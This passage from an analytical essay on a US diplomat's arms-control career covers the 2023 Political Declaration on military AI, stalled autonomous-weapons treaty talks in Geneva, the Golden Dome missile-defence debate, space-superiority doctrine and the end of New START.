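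The government also softened the measure on switching systems off. Under the February version, states were to design military AI so that they could deactivate any system that showed unintended behaviour. In the final text, deactivation is only an example of an appropriate safeguard. That flexibility makes sense for a program that sorts personnel files, but governments have the same flexibility with weapons.

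### Endorsements and working groups

Vice President Harris announced the first 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports 47 later that month. There were 54 by early April 2024, when Stewart gave her interview to the Arms Control Association, and another 14 states had attended a recent meeting as observers. Russia and China did not join.

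The endorsing states set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain chaired one on assurance, the technical work of establishing that a system is reliable enough to trust. Canada and Portugal chaired one on accountability, and Austria chaired the third. Stewart said she was excited to have Austria, which also helped lead the campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Stewart's bureau issued the Declaration, and she promoted it abroad and explained the groups' work, but it was not mainly her creation. Jenkins outranked her and had presented the policy in The Hague. Much of the content came from the Pentagon, which had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. The measure on unintended bias, for example, closely follows one of those principles.

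### A treaty "eventually"

The Association's interviewers asked Stewart why the United States didn't seek a legally binding agreement on military AI. She said she saw a place for one "eventually", if states could agree on the best way forward. As with weapons in space, she wanted governments to first settle what the terms meant. AI was changing so quickly that a treaty might soon be out of date, and there was no standard definition of AI to put in it.

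She contrasted this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Members can update the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England.

The comparison partly undermines her case, because it shows that negotiators can write a treaty that keeps up with technology. The Convention's ban also doesn't depend on the schedules, since chlorine is on none of them but was still illegal as a weapon in Syria. A treaty could similarly forbid attacks that no human can control, whatever technique the weapon uses.

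Dozens of governments accepted the Declaration's working definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. This loose definition is good enough for guidelines. The campaign sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not have to define AI. A treaty on AI itself would need a more precise definition, because its members may accuse each other of violations.

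States did disagree about how to define those weapons. In May 2023 the chairman of a UN-backed expert group in Geneva proposed describing them as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention. China objected that this was unclear, and Russia said the group hadn't discussed it enough. Stewart was right that a treaty faced a problem of definition, but she misidentified the problem.

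### Changed uses and automation bias

When asked what the Declaration was meant to prevent, Stewart gave the example of a military that designs an AI system for one purpose and then, during operations, moves it to another setting without changing it.

Suppose an army has a program that picks out military vehicles in aerial images. In desert tests, it finds every military vehicle and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a military one. If an area contains 100 of each, the program flags 101 vehicles, only one of them civilian. The army then uses it over a city with 10 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. At the same error rate, it flags 110 vehicles, 100 of them civilian. The error rate would probably rise too, because city streets look different from the desert images the developers trained it on.

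A commander who knew only the desert results would have good reason to trust the program. Under the Declaration, states should define each system's use and test it within that use, so they should test the program again if they move it to a city. An army at war will be tempted to skip the new tests, and nobody outside it would know.

The danger is greater when the people checking the program's output trust it too much and approve its recommendations without thinking, a tendency called automation bias. Shortly before the interview, journalists had reported that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza, with little human review of its errors. The Israeli military disputed the reports. The interviewers told Stewart she didn't have to judge whether the reports were accurate, but asked whether this was the kind of automation bias the Declaration said states should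 avoid.

Stewart agreed that countries should take steps to prevent automation bias, but said she couldn't speak about Lavender. An American official could hardly have condemned a close ally in wartime based on press reports. But she could have answered the question by saying only that a system used as the reports described would fall short of the Declaration. Her caution also illustrates a weakness of political commitments. No court or inspectorate polices them, so they depend on governments being willing to criticise each other.

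The Declaration's remedy for automation bias is training. Training helps people who have the time and authority to reject a recommendation, but it is of little use to an officer who has to approve a long list of targets quickly. The text sets no minimum review time and does not require a second source of evidence.

### The campaign for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. One of its officials called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. A week after the Declaration's launch in The Hague, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude one by 2026.

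Stewart told her interviewers that she saw all these efforts as consistent. The United States took part in the expert group in Geneva and had supported an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. She said the Declaration dealt with a different and wider subject.

She was legally right, because a state can endorse the Declaration and still negotiate a treaty, as Austria intended to do, and the final text says that it does not prejudice discussions elsewhere. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the Austrian resolution by 164 votes to 5 on 1 November 2023, the day Harris announced the first endorsements. But the resolution only asked for governments' views and a report, and Boulanin writes that the United States supported it on the condition that it named the Geneva group as the main forum. That group works by consensus, so the United States could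 block any treaty there.

The government was also less open to negotiations than Stewart's answer suggested. In March 2023 the State Department (2023) told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding agreement, because states disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. The department wanted the group to clarify how existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and argued that supporters of a treaty should welcome this as a necessary first step.

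American diplomats then resisted some of the clarifications. In May, the week before Stewart's speech, the chairman of the group proposed that the people responsible for an autonomous weapon must be able to interrupt or disable it where feasible. The United States and Britain objected that the laws of war contain no such rule and that it would hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than other weapons. They also opposed a requirement that the weapons be reliable and traceable, although the Pentagon's AI principles include both words.

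Three months earlier, the United States had urged all states to build AI systems they could deactivate, but it would not let the group describe this practice as an obligation. Its objection had some basis, since an artillery shell can't be recalled either, and a good practice need not be a legal duty. The United States was promoting the Declaration while delaying a treaty, though the two were compatible.

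### The Trump administration and the Geneva decision

Nazir and Imtiaz write that the Trump administration has not rescinded the Declaration but appears to pay it little attention. Stewart told the Ralph Bunche Institute in 2026 that the administration had so far implied that it didn't want regulations on AI or more rules in space because it thought American innovation could win these arms races.

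The next test came in November 2026, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The expert group works under this Convention, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September, American and Russian opposition had already raised doubts about whether talks then under way would produce international rules (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, like Russia, wanted fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

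Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, supporters had given up the word "protocol" and offered to negotiate "an instrument" that might not be binding but would contain "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate". On 21 November the meeting agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

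Løvold, who writes for a group that favours a treaty, blames both countries and says both had weakened earlier drafts. But in his account of the final hours, all the reported objections are Russian. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, while acknowledging that Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. The result is a small advance on the decision of November 2023, when the same body told its experts to work on "elements of an instrument" without settling its legal status. The experts now have until 2028 to produce the instrument itself, and its legal status is still undecided.

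Stewart's description of the Trump administration fits its position in Geneva. But the Biden administration had also refused to start negotiating a binding agreement, so US policy on autonomous weapons changed less than her remark might suggest. The larger difference is that Biden's officials presented their guidelines as groundwork for a possible treaty and kept seeking other governments' support for them.

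Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the Convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto the text there, but they could refuse to join, which would leave two of the leading developers of these weapons free to continue.

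## After government: missile defence, space and the case for arms control, 2025–2026

Stewart resigned on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, according to Upper Valley Business Alliance's *A Diplomat's Role*. Paul Dean, who had also filled in before she arrived, ran the bureau until May. On 11 July the State Department abolished her post in a wider reorganisation. Arms control work continued without its own assistant secretary in a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, formed by merging her former bureau with the one that worked to stop weapons spreading to more countries.

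Stewart joined the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute in Washington, as executive vice president. The Council announced on 8 December 2025 that she would become chief executive, according to Longterm Wiki. She had taken over by February 2026, when she spoke on space governance at the Munich Security Conference, according to the Council's Center for Climate and Security. She is also a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva.

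### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, a week after Stewart left office, Trump ordered the missile defence programme that became Golden Dome. Its most disputed part is a plan for interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range ballistic missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes after launch when the engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see at that stage and has not yet released its warheads.

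Stewart criticised the plan that December in *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition* (Facini and Stewart, 2025), an article written with Andrew Facini, the Council's communications director. They think the interceptors have a better technical chance of working than President Reagan's similar scheme of the 1980s, but they worry about what would happen if the interceptors worked. Since the 1960s, each nuclear power has been deterred partly by the knowledge that the other could retaliate. If the United States could stop much of a Russian missile attack, Russia would look for other ways to be sure of hitting back.

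They also argue that a rival could overwhelm the shield cheaply. This is compatible with the first point, because a shield that couldn't stop thousands of warheads might still stop the few that survived an American first strike. Russian planners would have to allow for that possibility years before anyone knew how well the interceptors worked.

According to the article, interceptors in space would be useless against weapons that stay in the atmosphere or travel under water. This is true of cruise missiles and torpedoes, but not of every hypersonic weapon. An ordinary long-range missile carries Russia's Avangard glider into space, and an interceptor could in principle destroy that missile before it releases the glider. After release, the glider can manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere, where an interceptor from orbit would have little chance of hitting it.

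Facini and Stewart expect rivals to respond by building more of the weapons the interceptors can't reach, or by firing more missiles than the interceptors can handle. Stein, Lewis and Lair's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* offers a way to test the second possibility. Interceptors in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. The defender therefore needs many in orbit for each one that can reach a missile in time.

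The number of interceptors needed depends heavily on how long the missile burns. Suppose an interceptor travels at 4 kilometres a second and launches 30 seconds after the missile. If the missile burns for 190 seconds, the interceptor has 160 seconds to reach it and can cover 640 kilometres. If the missile burns for 100 seconds, the interceptor can cover only 280 kilometres. The area within its reach is about a fifth as large, so the defender needs roughly five times as many interceptors.

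Stein and colleagues calculate that stopping a handful of North Korean missiles with the shorter burn time would take more than 5,000 interceptors, though North Korea may not be able to build such missiles yet. Defending against missiles from China's silos would take several thousand interceptors on the most favourable assumptions and tens of thousands on less favourable ones. By comparison, Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. Roughly a fifth of the interceptors would need replacing every year.

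The attacker's countermeasures are much simpler. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn need weigh only 5 per cent more than a normal one. Facini and Stewart also mention decoys, but these are a more serious problem for defences that attack warheads later in flight, because most decoys separate from a missile after its engines stop. A successful boost-phase interceptor would already have destroyed the missile by then. To draw off boost-phase interceptors, the attacker would have to launch whole dummy missiles, which Stein and colleagues include among the likely responses.

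These calculations support the article's claim about cost, but they suggest that rivals don't need exotic weapons. Stein and colleagues consider faster-burning missiles and larger salvos fairly harmless to stability. They worry more about rivals attacking the interceptors with lasers, anti-satellite missiles or nuclear weapons in orbit.

### The case for building it

Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton make the opposing case in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*. Dalton had been under secretary of the Air Force in the same administration as Stewart. They call Golden Dome a "reasonable response" to threats that were growing before Trump announced it. China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and in 2021 tested a weapon that enters orbit before descending on its target. Russia has developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon,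 a nuclear-armed torpedo. Swope and Dalton see no sign that either country wants a balance of forces, and think the United States would be safer with superiority.

Golden Dome came too late to have caused these programmes. Facini and Stewart anticipate this objection and don't claim that it did. They trace the Russian weapons to earlier American missile defences, which Putin gave as his reason when he announced the weapons in 2018. At a Cato Institute panel in June 2026, Stewart and Jon Wolfsthal, a former Obama adviser, agreed that missile defence had helped to drive the Russian programmes and that Golden Dome would add to the pressure. Wolfsthal doubted that it explained China's build-up so far, but thought it would probably persuade China that its planned force might be too small.

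Swope and Dalton accept that Russia and China may develop weapons to defeat Golden Dome, but argue that rivals also try to defeat stealth aircraft and nobody concludes that the United States should give up stealth. But a rival's better radar only makes the aircraft less useful. If Russia responds to Golden Dome with more nuclear missiles and torpedoes, the United States will face more weapons than before, and will still face them if the shield fails.

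Austin Long, a nuclear strategist on the Cato panel, was less concerned about how adversaries might react. He thought some unease among them was good for deterrence, and recalled that Reagan's programme had worried the Soviet Union without causing panic. He added that Russia's new weapons were not necessarily a wise use of its money. An arms race can cost Russia more than it costs the United States, but that is hard to count on when the United States would have to regularly replace thousands of satellites.

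### The proposed bargain

Facini and Stewart want Washington to offer to discuss, and possibly limit, the space-based interceptors. In return, Russia and China would have to show equal restraint over weapons such as Burevestnik, Poseidon and China's orbital system. The Pentagon could then concentrate on sensors and on shorter-range defences against more likely attacks. They add that using the interceptors could create a great deal of debris, which would undercut the anti-satellite test pledge Stewart promoted in office.

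They insist that this would not be unilateral disarmament, since the United States would hold back only if the others did. It is less clear whether Russia and China would offer anything in return. There is a precedent for bargaining over a missile defence system that does not exist. At Reykjavik in 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep nuclear cuts if Reagan would confine his programme to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. But if countermeasures are as cheap as Stein and colleagues believe, Russia and China could build them instead and keep their other weapons.

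The article contains little about verification, although Stewart had long objected that nobody could define or verify a ban on weapons in space. A limit on interceptors would be easier to check in one respect, because no country could hide the thousands of satellites that a useful shield needs. A few test interceptors could still pass for ordinary satellites.

The following year, Stewart presented the proposal more cautiously. She told the Cato audience that Golden Dome was a good subject for talks with Russia and China, "not necessarily to restrict ourselves", but to explain why the United States thought it necessary. She also praised the effort, begun under earlier administrations, to link existing sensors and defences. Washington could offer an explanation more easily than a limit, but an explanation would give Russia and China much less reason to change their own plans.

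She also raised a danger that the article had not mentioned. In a future war, an enemy might fire a larger salvo because it expected Golden Dome to stop part of it. If the shield performed worse than expected, the attack would do more damage than the enemy intended, and the war could escalate. She compared this with Iran's missile attack on Israel, in which Iran may have had to guess how many missiles would get through. The risk exists with any missile defence, but a shield that has never faced a real attack would make the guess much harder.

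### "Space superiority"

Stewart made a similar argument about the US Space Force in her 2026 podcast for the Ralph Bunche Institute. Under its recent doctrine, the service seeks "space superiority", which she described as the ability to control space, moving freely there while denying adversaries the same freedom. The Obama administration had avoided such language so as not to feed an arms race. The Biden administration, she said, accepted that wars might be fought in space but still tried not to provoke rivals.

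Stewart complained that announcing an intention to deny others the use of space encourages them to build weapons against American satellites, which in turn gives the Space Force a reason to ask for more. She did not object to the Space Force preparing for war. Armed forces on the ground depend on satellites for navigation, communications and missile warning, and those satellites need protection. She preferred the term "bodyguard satellites", which several countries use for spacecraft that protect other satellites, though she acknowledged that these satellites could also attack.

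Wording probably matters less than she suggests. Russia and China continued to develop anti-satellite weapons during the Obama years, when American officials chose their words carefully. Military planners also look at what a satellite can do, even if it is called a bodyguard. Her argument is more persuasive about the underlying policy, because a force that plans to deny others the use of space will buy different equipment from one that plans only to protect its own satellites.

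She was also wary of drawing lessons from the American operation in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The Space Force had helped keep communications working and disrupt Venezuelan defences. Stewart considered this a success, but pointed out that a country with its own advanced space forces would be much better able to jam signals or break into computer networks. At the Cato panel, she recommended making satellites more resistant to attack, including nuclear attack, and strengthening the Outer Space Treaty. Tougher satellites would protect the United States without threatening anyone, but she noted that many other countries couldn't afford them.

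### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments made no formal agreement. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a better one. Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START and sits on the board of Stewart's Council, welcomed this aim in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (Gottemoeller, 2026), but still saw value in a short extension. On 11 February Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

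Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges, so the expiry mainly removed the legal limits. It also ended the promise not to interfere with the satellites and other systems that each side used to monitor the other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes a possible consequence, in which an early-warning satellite suddenly goes blind and analysts suspect that an attack has begun.

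Some former officials saw an opportunity. Timothy Morrison, who advised Trump in his first term, spoke of a "blank slate" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*, and wanted to consider whether a new treaty should cover novel weapons. Others in the same article wanted it to include every nuclear power. But China, with about 600 warheads, refuses to join formal talks while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) argues that requiring Chinese participation could mean no limits. It adds that Golden Dome gives Russia and China another reason to expand their arsenals.

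Pressure for a larger American arsenal had begun under Biden. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, who then held Stewart's former job at the National Security Council, said the United States might need to deploy more weapons if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* treats this as groundwork for expansion after New START. Experts still disagree about whether an arms race has begun, according to CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START*, which draws partly on data from Stewart's Council.

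At the Cato panel, the moderator mentioned the treaty's expiry and asked Stewart whether American nuclear doctrine was an obstacle to arms control. She thought doctrine alone neither prevented nor produced agreements, since it had changed little under successive presidents while negotiations had started and stopped. She put more weight on diplomacy, on how threatened each country felt, and on whether an administration believed that reducing risks served its own interests.

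Doctrine can't account for the timing of agreements, for the reasons she gives, but it can still restrict what a government will sign. One aim of American strategy is damage limitation, which includes being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. As China builds more missiles, the United States needs more warheads to pursue this aim, unless it leaves some Chinese missiles untargeted. A doctrine that was compatible with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads in 2010 may therefore make that limit harder to accept now.

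Stewart also objected to how governments used the word "modernisation". She said the Obama officials who negotiated New START had used it to mean keeping existing weapons safe, secure and effective, whereas Russia and China now used it for new types of weapon and larger arsenals. She questioned whether the United States should start new nuclear programmes when the war with Iran had shown that US conventional forces were struggling.

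### The Oxford talk

Her next public lecture on the subject was due on 2 December 2026 at Nuffield College, Oxford. The college's announcement, *Rebuilding the Foundations of Arms Control*, says that the prospects for new treaties are increasingly uncertain but that states still have strong reasons to avoid miscalculation and a catastrophic war. Stewart was to discuss whether starting with practical steps to manage these risks, rather than with a formal treaty, could prepare the way for more ambitious agreements.

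Cold War history partly supports this order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up weapons, and by 1972 both had other reasons to want limits, including the cost of competing in missile defence. The incremental approach also needs a partner willing to take the first step, and China had given no real answer to the small steps Stewart proposed in 2023.
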